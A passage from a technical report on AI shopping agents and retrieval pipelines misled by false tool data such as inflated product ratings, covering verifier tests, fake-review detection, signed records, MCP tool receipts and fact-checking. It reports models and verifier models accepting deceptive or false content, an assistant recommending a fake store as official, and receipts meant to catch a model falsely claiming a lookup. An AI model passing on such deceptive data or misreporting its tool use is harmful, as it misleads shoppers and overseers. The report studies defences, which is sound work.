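| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results existed | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID came from | 100% | 94% |

Some of the clear texts also included instructions on what not to claim, so the missing facts may not account for all of the improvement. Labelling the IDs hardly helped. When asked for the number of a page scan, the models kept giving the document's number. Source labels similarly had little effect on the models in Yang and colleagues' test. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction between the two kinds of ID.

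To test the verifiers, Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool output supported it. In the first three categories, they accepted the false answer all 90 times with the misleading text and rejected it all 90 times with the clear text. Verifiers also accepted 92% to 95% of the false answers that agents themselves had written from misleading text in those categories, even though each verifier came from a different company than the agent. Using a different model adds little independence if it reads the same output.

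In another test, Jeffries varied the question and the evidence given to the verifiers. Two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers written by agents. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted these answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifier whether an answer was true made no difference without outside evidence, and that evidence helped only partly when the question was whether the record supported the answer. A verifier asked whether the air fryer's record supports "4.9 stars from 9,800 reviews" should answer yes, even though that is false. To catch the false rating, the verifier would need outside evidence and to be asked whether the answer is true.

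The cases came from known faults in one system, so these rates don't indicate how common such faults are. The agents also had to answer from one tool result, whereas a deployed agent could make more calls.

Jeffries got better results by giving coding agents the system's source code and asking them to compare each formatter's text with what the code did. The agents found both of the known faults that were still live and twelve more. The same prompt also turned up faults in OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source agent systems, and OpenClaw has adopted the fix. Jeffries already knew the archive system's faults when writing the prompt, which may have improved the results on that system. But the coding agents also had evidence that the verifiers lacked, because the code showed the 20-result limit that the formatter had left out.

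## Testing a record for implausible values

A retrieval pipeline can run ordinary code on a record before passing it to the model. The code can do exact arithmetic, compare the record with thousands of others and store what the feed contained last week, and it applies its rules every time. It can't determine whether buyers really liked the air fryer. But these plausibility checks need no second source for the rating, so a pipeline can run them on every record with little computation.

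### Ranges and arithmetic

The simplest rules set limits on individual fields. A rating must fall within its scale, which rules out 7 out of 5. A review count must be a whole number, and a product with no reviews can't have a rating. A price range for each category, such as $15 to $600 for air fryers, would catch the $8,999 price the fryer was given when the developer forgot to convert cents to dollars, but the false record passes all of these rules.

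Some ratings are impossible for a given number of reviews. Three whole-star reviews can average 4.67 or 5 but nothing in between, so a plain average of 4.9 from three reviews must be wrong. The test stops working once a product has ten reviews if ratings are shown to one decimal place, or 100 reviews if they are shown to two, because every rating is then possible.

A star breakdown, the number of reviews at each star level, allows a stronger test. Multiplying each star level by its number of reviews, adding the results, and dividing by the total number of reviews must give the average rating. The table shows one breakdown that fits the fryer's genuine reviews and another that a seller could invent.

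| Stars | Genuine | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 189 | 9,280 |
| 4 | 50 | 300 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 15 | 40 |
| 1 | 36 | 100 |
| Total reviews | 310 | 9,800 |
| Average | 4.1 | 4.9 |

If the seller changed only the average and the count, the breakdown would still add up to 310 reviews and 4.1 stars, and the code would find the mismatch. A seller who also typed in the second column would pass the check. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because some sites give recent reviews more weight. The larger problem is that neither UCP's rating fields nor OpenAI's feed includes a breakdown.

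### Comparison with similar products

An outlier score measures how far a value lies from those of similar products. The usual version subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but a few huge bestsellers can distort both. A robust score uses the median and the quartiles, which extreme values hardly affect:

score = (value − median) / ((upper quartile − lower quartile) / 1.349)

The constant 1.349 makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Review counts are very uneven, so it makes sense to take their logarithms first. A pipeline might flag any score above 3 or below −3.

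Gandhi and colleagues give quartiles for about 3,150 Amazon products that competed closely with buyers of fake reviews: 4.15, 4.38 and 4.56 for ratings, and 85, 274 and 905 for review counts. A real check would use current data on air fryers alone, but these figures show roughly how the score behaves.

| Product | Rating | Score | Reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air fryer, true figures | 4.1 | −0.9 | 310 | 0.1 |
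| Air fryer, false figures | 4.9 | 1.7 | 9,800 | 2.0 |
| Typical buyer of fake reviews | 4.40 | 0.1 | 77 | −0.7 |

The false record passes the outlier test. It would need about 53,000 reviews to reach a score of 3, and no rating could score that high, since a perfect 5.0 scores only 2.0. The last row uses the median rating and review count of products that bought reviews. Those products had almost the same ratings as their competitors and far fewer reviews, so an outlier test would miss most of them.

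The test works better on prices. A rule that flagged anything below half the price of the cheapest comparable product would have caught the $6 candle in the No Hacks shopping test, where the next cheapest cost $24. It would also flag some genuine clearance sales.

### Growth over time

A product collects reviews gradually, so its age limits how many it is likely to have. The median competitor in Gandhi and colleagues' data had been on Amazon for 12.7 months, which suggests a typical rate of about 22 reviews a month. If the air fryer went on sale ten months ago, its 9,800 reviews would average 980 a month, about 45 times that rate.

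A pipeline that stores old copies of the feed can do more. If a product had n₁ reviews averaging r₁ last week and has n₂ averaging r₂ today, the new reviews must average

(n₂r₂ − n₁r₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

If the seller raises the average to 4.9 while the count grows from 310 to 330, the 20 new reviews would have to average 17.3 stars, which is impossible. If the seller also raises the count to 9,800, the new reviews need to average only 4.93 stars. That is possible, but 9,490 new reviews in a week is a strong reason to doubt the record.

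A jump like this can have an honest explanation, such as a marketplace starting to pool the reviews of several colours of a product, or an aggregator merging two listings. A patient seller can also avoid the jump, because a count that grows by 10% a week goes from 310 to 9,800 in 37 weeks. A new listing has no history to compare against.

If a feed includes star breakdowns, the pipeline can compare their shape over time as well as their average. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measure how far, in stars, the recent reviews would have to move to match the product's past breakdown. They then subtract the distance expected by chance in a sample of that size, so a positive result means the difference is larger than expected by chance.

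Guo and colleagues tested this by adding artificial manipulation to historical Amazon reviews. In one test, the manipulation changed the breakdown of ratings but left the average the same. Scores based on the shape of the breakdown separated accounts that took part in the manipulation from matched accounts that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.909 or 0.967 depending on the distance measure. A score based on the average did no better than guessing. They warn that a deviation doesn't establish intent. For example, a faulty batch of air fryers would also change the breakdown.

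### The Bayesian average

Many ranking systems have a different worry, which is that a product with three perfect reviews will outrank one with hundreds of good ones. The Bayesian average deals with this by treating every product as if it started with C extra reviews at a typical rating, m. For a product with n reviews averaging r, it is

(C·m + n·r) / (C + n)

The table uses C = 50 and m = 4.3.

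| Product | Rating | Reviews | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 5.0 | 3 | 4.34 |
| Honest competitor | 4.7 | 120 | 4.58 |
| Air fryer, true figures | 4.1 | 310 | 4.13 |
| Air fryer, false figures | 4.9 | 9,800 | 4.90 |

The formula lowers the new product's score almost to the typical rating, because three reviews are weak evidence. It leaves the false 4.9 unchanged, because 9,800 reviews would be strong evidence if they existed. A seller who can enter the review count can therefore avoid this adjustment. Inflating the count raises the score most for products with few reviews. A false 4.9 scores 4.35 with five reviews, 4.82 with the fryer's true count of 310, and 4.90 with 9,800.

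Gandhi and colleagues use a formula that does allow for manipulation. If p is the probability that a product with a given rating has bought reviews, then

expected quality = p × (quality if manipulated) + (1 − p) × (displayed rating)

They estimate that fake reviews raised the ratings of the products that bought them by 0.7 stars on average. With that discount applied to the table, the air fryer would fall below its honest competitor only if p were at least 46 percentage points higher for the fryer. When 401 survey participants looked at Amazon product pages, the gap was far smaller, with an average estimate of p of 42% for products that had bought reviews and 39% for those that hadn't. A useful discount therefore needs a better way to identify products that bought reviews.

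### Timing, reviewers and text

The individual reviews provide better evidence, since they show who wrote them, when, and in what words. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared these kinds of evidence on about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had sought reviews in Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products. Its classifier was trained on 80% of the products and tested on the rest.

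| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 75% | 86% |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 34% | 79% |
| All of these | 83% | 88% |

The network links two products when the same person has reviewed both. Ordinary products draw their reviewers from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews share a much smaller pool of reviewers, so their products form tight clusters. A seller can ask for different wording or slower posting, but finding reviewers who have never worked for another seller costs more.

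These error rates, though low for research, are high for a shop. If one product in ten has purchased reviews, then out of 1,000 products the full classifier would flag 83 of the 100 with purchased reviews and 107 of the 900 without, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The real result might be somewhat better, because some of the comparison products may have had purchased reviews that the researchers didn't see.

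Researchers report similar or better results with newer methods. In *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached up to 89.8% accuracy on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social shopping platform. They note that organised groups review the same product at different times to avoid creating a burst of reviews, and that new products are especially hard to judge because few people have reviewed them.

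In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to recover 92.2% of the reviewers they had separately observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87% belonged to products seen in the Facebook groups. The other 13 could be false alarms or unobserved campaigns. The 87% rate may not hold for lower-ranked bursts, where the evidence is weaker.

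None of this would help against a false review count typed into a feed, because the fryer's 9,490 extra reviews have no authors, dates or text to analyse.

### Reviews written by AI

Language models have made the text of a review much weaker evidence that the review is genuine. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 people to distinguish 25 real Amazon reviews from 25 written by ChatGPT o1, which they had told to vary its length, use slang and make typing mistakes. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance, and identified 36% of the fakes.

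Seven language models did no better, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. On average they caught only 9% of the fakes, because most models labelled nearly everything as real. Grok-3 labelled all 50 reviews as real. The sample was small, and models newer than these, which date from early 2025, may do better. But newer models can also write better fakes, and a seller can ask one to rephrase a review. According to *TH-GNN* (2026), paraphrasing removes the statistical traces that detectors look for in AI-written text, while links between reviewers and products remain informative.

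Detecting AI text is also different from detecting fake reviews. A real buyer may use a chatbot to tidy up a review, and the fake reviewers recruited on Facebook could write theirs by hand. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* reports on 30,000 reviews of 500 bestsellers, checked with a detector that Pangram sells. Its 3% figure doesn't measure the share of reviews that are fake.

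In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) compared groups of reviews to avoid having to judge individual texts. They studied more than 13 million reviews on Trustpilot, a business review site, around the dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released models or cut prices. In the week after these events, unverified reviews shifted towards one star and away from five, compared with verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience. The effect was modest and came mainly from model releases, which also set off short bursts of reviews.

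Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. Another possibility is that Trustpilot, which says it flags about 6% of unverified reviews as fake, is better at removing false praise than false criticism. If firms were attacking competitors, a pipeline that looks only for suspiciously high ratings would miss cases where the air fryer wins because someone pushed an honest competitor's rating down.

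### Fakespot and access to reviews

Shoppers used to have a free tool for some of this, a browser plug-in called Fakespot that warned them about false reviews (The Desk, *Mozilla to shut down Pocket, Fakespot in July*, 2025). Mozilla bought it in 2023 and built a version into its Firefox browser. It closed that version on 10 June 2025 and the rest on 1 July. Mozilla said Fakespot "didn't fit a model we could sustain", according to a user who quoted its announcement on Slickdeals (2025). That is a commercial reason and doesn't show whether the warnings were accurate.

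A replacement would have trouble getting the data. Android Authority's *Amazon's fight against data-scraping bots is hiding reviews from real users* (2026) reports that Amazon has limited how many reviews some visitors can see because it suspects them of being bots, and that some of them were ordinary customers. Overgoor and colleagues' method depends on public reviews, and they applied it at scale to a 2023 collection. If marketplaces keep restricting access to their reviews, only the marketplaces will be able to run the strongest checks.

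### False records that look normal

A pipeline could flag the air fryer's 9,800 reviews by lowering the outlier threshold from 3 to 2. But if the logarithms of review counts roughly follow a bell curve, the lower threshold would also flag about 2% of products with genuine counts. These would be the bestsellers, which are often what the shopper should buy.

The seller could respond by choosing less impressive numbers. A false rating of 4.7 from 900 reviews has outlier scores of 1.1 and 0.7, and its Bayesian average of 4.68 is still higher than the honest competitor's 4.58. If the seller enters these figures when the listing first appears, there is no earlier snapshot to compare them with, although the count may look high for a new product. Osborne reports that review brokers have likewise found new ways around detection as it has improved.

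Small manipulations can do a lot of damage. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) simulated a rating system in which popular items attract more attention. A malicious reviewer who gave only two ratings, the highest to the worst item and the lowest to the best, did more harm than one who rated many items dishonestly. Two ratings would barely affect the results of any of the tests above.

Mistakes can be just as hard to see. In ToxicBench, some of the false returns attached a correct number to the wrong label. A shopping feed can do the same if an aggregator gives the air fryer the rating of a better model from the same maker. Every number is plausible because it is true of the other model. Real customers wrote that model's reviews at a normal pace, and the star breakdown adds up.

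## Proving where a record came from

Source attestation is cryptographic evidence that identifies who issued a record and shows that nobody has altered it since. It could expose a mistake that leaves every number looking plausible, such as an aggregator giving the air fryer another model's rating. If the marketplace had signed the rating together with the product's identifier, the mislabelled record would no longer match its signature.

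### What an ordinary web connection proves

Most data feeds already use some cryptography because they travel over HTTPS, which secures web traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security). The server first presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular domain name. The client and server then agree on secret session keys, which they use to encrypt the data and detect changes. An assistant that fetches a record from the marketplace's domain can therefore verify that the record came from whoever controls that domain and that nobody changed it on the way.

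HTTPS protects data over only one connection. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) notes that data may cross several TLS connections in a row, for example when a gateway decrypts it and passes it on. If an aggregator supplies the feed, HTTPS authenticates the aggregator, not the marketplace where the records originated.

The assistant also can't pass the evidence on to anyone else. The client holds the same session keys as the server, so it could forge a transcript of the exchange. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a transcript to a screenshot of a bank balance, which its owner could have edited.

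Finally, someone can control a domain without being the company its name suggests. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that when someone asked Perplexity where to buy clothing from Stussy, a streetwear brand, it recommended a fake store, us-stussy.com. Perplexity called it the official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items." The real store is stussy.com. Whoever runs us-stussy.com can get a valid certificate for that name because they control it. HTTPS would then protect the fake store's records from tampering.

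Podqi, which monitors the web for intellectual property infringement, asked popular AI tools where to buy particular brands, and more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. That category is broad, so the share of answers that would have led to a scam is probably lower. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to cloned websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm.

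A list of brands' genuine domains would have caught the Stussy store, but somebody has to compile it and keep it up to date. Signatures need similar upkeep, because a valid signature means little unless the buyer knows whose key produced it.

### Signing a record

Suppose the marketplace wants to sign the air fryer's rating so that anyone can check it later. The process has six steps:

1. The marketplace adds a time to the record, and usually an expiry date. Otherwise someone could keep an old record with a better rating and send it again. For a live request, the assistant can instead send a nonce, a random number used once, which the marketplace includes in its reply to show that the reply is new.
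2. It puts the record in a standard form. `{"rating": 4.1, "count": 310}` and `{"count":310,"rating":4.10}` contain the same data but different characters. A fixed rule for field order, spacing and number format removes these differences.
3. It computes a hash, a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function derives from the data. Changing 4.1 to 4.9 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one.
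4. It signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. The result is a digital signature. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
5. The retrieval pipeline verifies the record on receipt. It puts the record in the same standard form, hashes it, and checks the signature and the time. It also checks that the public key really belongs to the marketplace, using a certificate or a list of trusted keys.
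6. The pipeline stores the signature with the signed record. If it copies only the rating into a cache or a summary, no later program can check where the number came from.

The table shows what this procedure would and would not catch.

| What happens to the rating | Signature | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace signs 4.1 and the record arrives unchanged | Valid | Correct |
| The marketplace signs 4.1 and an aggregator changes it to 4.9 | Invalid | False |
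| The marketplace signs 4.1 and an aggregator converts it to 82% | Invalid | Correct |
| The marketplace signs 4.1, and someone resends the record after the average has fallen to 3.6 | Valid until it expires | Out of date |
| The marketplace signs a 4.9 that rests on paid reviews | Valid | Misleading |

The problem in the third row matters in practice because aggregators reformat most of what they receive. An aggregator would have to forward the original signed record along with its own version. If it also signed its version, that signature would prove only that the aggregator issued it. A product record may combine a price from the shop, a rating from the marketplace and a specification that the aggregator inferred, so ideally whoever produced each part would sign it.

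Many of the systems below use a signature scheme called Ed25519. Its signatures are only 64 bytes long, and an ordinary computer can create or check one in well under a millisecond. Keeping the private keys safe is harder, and a thief who steals one can sign false records and date them to before the theft.

Software should check the signature, since a language model can't verify one by reading it. Telling the model that the signature is valid may not help much, since source and reliability labels had little effect on models in Yang and colleagues' test.

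Some systems from 2026 are designed to preserve information about origin after the first check. *ContextNest* (2026) tracks which documents informed an AI system's answer, who wrote them and whether anyone has tampered with them. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) sorts an agent's information by origin into seven categories and provides no function for signing two of them, untrusted tool content and the model's own prose. An agent therefore can't store a seller's claim and later retrieve it as a signed fact.

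### Standards for signed data

HTTP Message Signatures, which Backman and colleagues edited for the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would let a marketplace sign its API responses. The sender chooses which parts of a response to sign and adds the signature to the headers, the metadata that precedes the content. The recipient rebuilds the signed text from the response it receives, so the signature stays valid despite harmless changes in transit, such as reordered headers.

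HTTP Message Signatures protects a response's content only if the sender puts a hash of the content in a header and signs that header. Otherwise, the signature can remain valid after someone changes a rating in the content. The standard leaves each application to decide how recipients find the right public key, and Backman and colleagues warn that it isn't a complete security system by itself. It has been a Proposed Standard since February 2024, but that status doesn't require marketplaces to sign their responses.

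Verifiable Credentials attach the signature to the data instead of the message. An issuer signs a set of claims, a holder keeps them, and a verifier checks them when the holder presents them. The marketplace could issue a credential for the fryer's rating, and the seller could include it in a feed to any shopping assistant. The marketplace would have to cooperate and set a short expiry date, because the seller would prefer to show the credential from the week when the rating was highest.

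Version 2.0 became a W3C standard in 2025. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* quotes W3C's chief executive, who mentions digital wallets for health, finance, travel and education, and identities for governments and organisations. A credential for an organisation's identity could help with cases like Stussy's, though the list doesn't include product ratings. If an issuer the assistant trusts had certified that the brand owns stussy.com, the assistant could have rejected us-stussy.com because it had no matching credential.

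The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for images, video and other media. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how a camera or editing program gathers statements about a file, such as how it was made or edited, into a signed bundle called a manifest. Trust in a manifest depends on who signed it, so C2PA maintains a list of trusted signers. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), the coalition also has a list of services that certify when a signature was made and a programme that tests whether products conform to the standard. The specification reached version 2.3 in January 2026.

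Makers of cameras and software have to add support for C2PA, and programs that display the files have to check the manifests. For a shopping assistant, the standard could help establish where a product photo or a picture in a review came from, but it would not authenticate the rating next to the picture.

### Proofs of what a website returned

All three standards fail if the marketplace won't sign anything. Other researchers have looked for ways to prove, without an ordinary website's help, what it returned. The main difficulty is that a TLS client can forge the transcript, so each method adds a witness to the connection.

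*Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) uses special hardware to prove where a record came from. It supplies web data to smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) and can't open web pages themselves. The contract sends a request to a server, which passes it to a program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the server's owner can't read or change. That program fetches the HTTPS page, extracts the answer and signs it. The contract then checks the signature.

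According to Town Crier's website, users need to trust only that Intel built the sealed area, called SGX, properly. This is a bigger assumption than it sounds, because an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from fully patched versions of two newer systems, using a device that costs under $1,000 (Siddique, 2026, *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*). The attack requires physical access to the machine, which its operator has. The blockchain company Chainlink acquired Town Crier, according to *Katal* (2019).

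*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hardware with a three-party connection between the website, a prover who wants to show what a page said, and a verifier. The prover and verifier each hold part of the key that authenticates the website's data, so the prover can't forge a response alone. The prover commits to the response it received before the verifier reveals its part of the key. The prover can then reveal a selected part of the page, or prove a statement about the page without revealing it. In tests over a long-distance network, connecting and sending a query took about 5.4 seconds, and the proofs for three sample applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

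Revealing only part of a page makes fraud possible. The fryer's page might also advertise a better model with a rating of 4.9, and a dishonest seller could reveal only that number, which really is on the website but belongs to a different product. DECO prevents this by making the prover show where the revealed text appears in the page's structure.

TLSNotary, which grew out of a 2013 post on a Bitcoin forum, works in a similar way. If the verifier can't be online during the connection, an independent witness called a notary takes their place and signs a statement that others can check later. Anyone relying on that statement has to trust that the notary didn't help the prover invent the session. A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several independent notaries.

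In tests by TLSNotary (2025), a proof for a 10-kilobyte response took about 5 seconds in a native program and 10 seconds in a browser. The project has since made the software faster and added a mode in which the verifier relays the traffic, which is quicker but relies on more assumptions. Some users still prefer trusted hardware. According to TLSNotary, Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, cut the time for its payment checks from about 30 seconds to less than one second by moving them from TLSNotary to trusted hardware.

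*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on calls to language models. A short call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly, 1.97 seconds through a trusted-hardware proxy and 2.46 seconds with a notary, excluding setup done in advance. The researchers recommend the proxy for public data such as price feeds, where it matters less if the hardware leaks the data. The same advice probably applies to ratings on product pages, which are also public.

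TLSNotary already has users but is not finished. PSE, the group that develops it, released the first beta version on 14 November 2026. Its roadmap scheduled version 1.0 for the second half of the year and lists support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused.

A shopping assistant that connects directly to the marketplace doesn't need a web proof to verify where a record came from, because it receives the record from the marketplace itself. Web proofs are useful when a seller or an aggregator passes on the marketplace's rating, or when the assistant's developer later has to show someone else what the marketplace returned. They are worthless when a shop proves what its own website displays, because the shop can put any number there.

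### Signed tool results for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, doesn't currently fill this gap. MCP's *Tools* (2026), from the July release, defines no signature field for tool results. Servers should put their name on every result, but MCP's documentation for Python programmers calls that name "self-reported and unverified" and warns against using it for security. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that authentication for servers on a network is limited to what TLS provides.

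The July release improved authorization, which controls who may call a tool, and tracing, which lets a developer follow a request through several systems. Siddique observes that neither lets an outsider who distrusts the operator check what happened.

Many projects now offer signed "receipts" for tool use. What a receipt proves depends on who holds the signing key. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google sign their models' tool calls so that their own platforms can detect tampering. The signature protects the request for a rating but not the rating that comes back, and third parties can't use it to establish where anything came from.

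In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software signs a hash of each tool's input and output. A model that falsely claims to have looked up the fryer would have no receipt for the lookup. But the company that runs the agent holds the key and could sign a false receipt. cMCP, the open-source gateway that Siddique describes, makes this harder by signing receipts inside trusted hardware. Its receipts show which tools an agent called and whether the company's policy allowed each call. They don't yet cover the tool server's own response.

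A buyer who wants to know where a rating came from needs a signature from the service that returned it. Two proposals would add signatures, but neither is part of MCP. *SMCP* (2026) would add a timestamp and a signature to every tool response. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in March and revised in August, would wrap existing MCP messages in signed envelopes and block replays.

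*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello. The service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log. If a marketplace returned a rating of 4.9 and later denied it, the owner could produce the saved response and show that its hash matches the one the marketplace signed. The company that runs a shopping agent might want such evidence if a regulator asked where a false rating came from.

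Sello's weakness, which Figuera acknowledges, is that services have to choose to issue receipts and today have no reason to. A marketplace that signs its ratings gives its critics evidence against it and may get little in return unless large buyers or regulators start to demand signatures.

Developers can also sign a tool itself, which is easy to confuse with signing the tool's output. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a signature on a tool's software identifies the publisher but does not guarantee what the software does with data. A correctly signed search tool can still return a false rating.

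### The oracle problem

A valid signature on the 4.9 rating proves that the marketplace issued it, but not that buyers liked the fryer. Blockchain developers call this gap the oracle problem, after the "oracles" that supply smart contracts with outside data. For example, a crop insurance contract might pay out when a weather feed reports a drought. The computers on the blockchain can all agree on what the feed reported, but they can't check whether the drought happened. *Blockchain-based Smart Contracts* (2017), a survey of research, described the lack of trustworthy feeds as an open problem and presented Town Crier as an attempt to solve it.

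Town Crier solves only part of the problem. A contract that uses it still depends on the website's data being valid, as *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) points out. DECO's security analysis assumes an honest server, and Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified. These assumptions are reasonable when the goal is to prove that nobody altered a response, but in the air fryer example the main risk is that they are false.

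Blockchain systems often use several oracles and accept the majority's answer. This protects against a dishonest oracle but not a dishonest source. If ten honest oracles read the fryer's page, all ten will report the same 4.9 rating, even if it is false. A stock price is easier to verify because many exchanges and traders observe it, whereas only the marketplace holds its purchase records.

A shopping assistant has one advantage over a smart contract, which is that it can check other sources, ask the shopper or decline to buy. The contract acts automatically on whatever its oracle supplies, and often nobody can reverse the payment.

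### Reviews tied to purchases

Attestation is more informative when data is signed closer to the event it describes. For example, the marketplace could sign evidence of each sale, rather than a finished average, and let others count the reviews.

At checkout, the marketplace would give the buyer a review token, a signed statement containing the product's identifier, the date and a random serial number. The buyer would attach the token to the review. The review site would check the signature and reject any serial number it had seen before. Anyone with access to the reviews and their tokens could then recalculate the average and the count. Amazon's "verified purchase" label does something similar, but shoppers can't check it themselves.

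Tokens would stop the easiest ways to inflate review counts. The seller couldn't type in 9,800 reviews, because 9,490 would have no token. An aggregator couldn't attach another model's reviews to the fryer, because their tokens would identify the other model.

Purchase tokens would not stop staged purchases. In the Facebook review trade that He and colleagues observed, reviewers bought the products and sellers paid them back through PayPal. Each of these reviewers would receive a genuine token. The marketplace could wait until the return period ended before issuing tokens, but it still wouldn't see a refund made through PayPal.

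If the marketplace keeps 15% of each $89.99 sale, a seller who stages a purchase to post a fake review loses about $13.50, plus the fryer. The 248 fakes needed to reach 4.5 stars would cost about $3,350 in fees, while 9,490 would cost about $128,000. A seller who buys from itself through other people's accounts could get the fryers back. Tokens would therefore make very large false counts expensive, but a seller could still afford a modest boost.

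How much a token proves also depends on who issues it. A shop that runs its own checkout could issue thousands of tokens without selling anything. A payment company would be more independent, but it typically sees the amount paid and not the product. A marketplace sees both, but it also earns a fee on every staged sale.

### A public history of ratings

Tokens also don't prevent a shop from hiding bad reviews, since readers can't tell from the total that any are missing. A public append-only log could help. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't change or remove existing ones without being caught.

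Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any earlier entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each step from the entry to the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

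A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. To prevent this, independent witnesses check and sign each new root. Browser makers and software developers already rely on such logs. Certificate Transparency records website certificates, and Sigstore's Rekor records software signatures.

A marketplace could publish each product's rating and review count in such a log every day. An assistant that had never seen the air fryer could look up its history and find that the count rose from 310 to 9,800 in a week. The marketplace couldn't rewrite last month's figures to hide the jump. At present, only a pipeline that has stored old copies of the feed can check for such a jump.

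If the log recorded every review token when the buyer used it, readers could compare the number of used tokens with the number of displayed reviews. A shop that had hidden 36 one-star reviews would have 36 more used tokens than displayed reviews. Some of the hidden reviews might have broken the site's rules, so the gap would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove fraud.

Figuera proposes using the log's own record of when an entry arrived, instead of the time its signer claims, to decide whether a stolen key was still valid. This would prevent a thief from backdating a false record.

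A log preserves both true and false entries, so a seller who buys reviews slowly would build up a public, tamper-proof but misleading history. The log also doesn't show what its operator never entered. The marketplace could leave out a bad day's figures, although readers who expected a daily entry would notice the gap.

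## Cross-checking a value against other sources

A cross-check compares a value with evidence from another source. A public log might show that a marketplace has reported the same 4.9 rating for an air fryer every day for a year, but an assistant needs other evidence to learn whether buyers liked it. A cross-check is most useful when the other source is independent, meaning that its errors don't come from the same origin, which rules out a second lookup in the marketplace's database.

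### Fact-checking in five steps

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents follow the procedure of human fact-checkers, which he divides into five steps. For the air fryer, they might look like this:

1. Choose which claims to check. Searching takes time and money, so the agent should start with claims that could do the most harm if they were false. Checkout will confirm the price, but the 4.9 rating could decide the purchase.
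2. Retrieve evidence. The agent looks for other reviews, product tests and complaints. Schlichtkrull suggests consulting databases of earlier fact-checks, since misleading claims tend to recur. The nearest equivalents for products are lists of recalled goods and known fake shops.
3. Assess the sources. The agent finds out who runs each site and whether they have misled people before.
4. Judge the claim. The agent weighs the evidence, and it needs a rule for cases where it finds nothing or the sources disagree.
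5. Report the finding. The agent tells the shopper what it believed and why.

Schlichtkrull tested part of this procedure on 19 models. Each model played a research agent that had retrieved a deceptive document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The test used 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In some runs, the model also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check on its source, or both. The table shows how often models included the document.

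| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |

Without protection, the models passed on 98% of the documents about useless products, a category that covers exaggerated, worthless and non-existent goods.

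The improvement is large, but Schlichtkrull supplied the fact-checks and warnings himself. The models never had to search for evidence or work out which sites to trust, so the experiment shows the effect of good evidence but not whether an agent can find it. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checking systems of the time judged 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. All 60 documents were deceptive, so the results also don't show how many honest documents a model would reject because of a mistaken warning. Llama 3.1 8B might reject many, since a single sentence made it reject nearly everything.

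Schlichtkrull's source warnings had far more effect than the one-word labels in Yang and colleagues' search test. A reasoned criticism of a source is probably more persuasive than a label. Schlichtkrull's models could also leave a document out, whereas Yang and colleagues' models had to give an answer.

### Three sources, or one source three times

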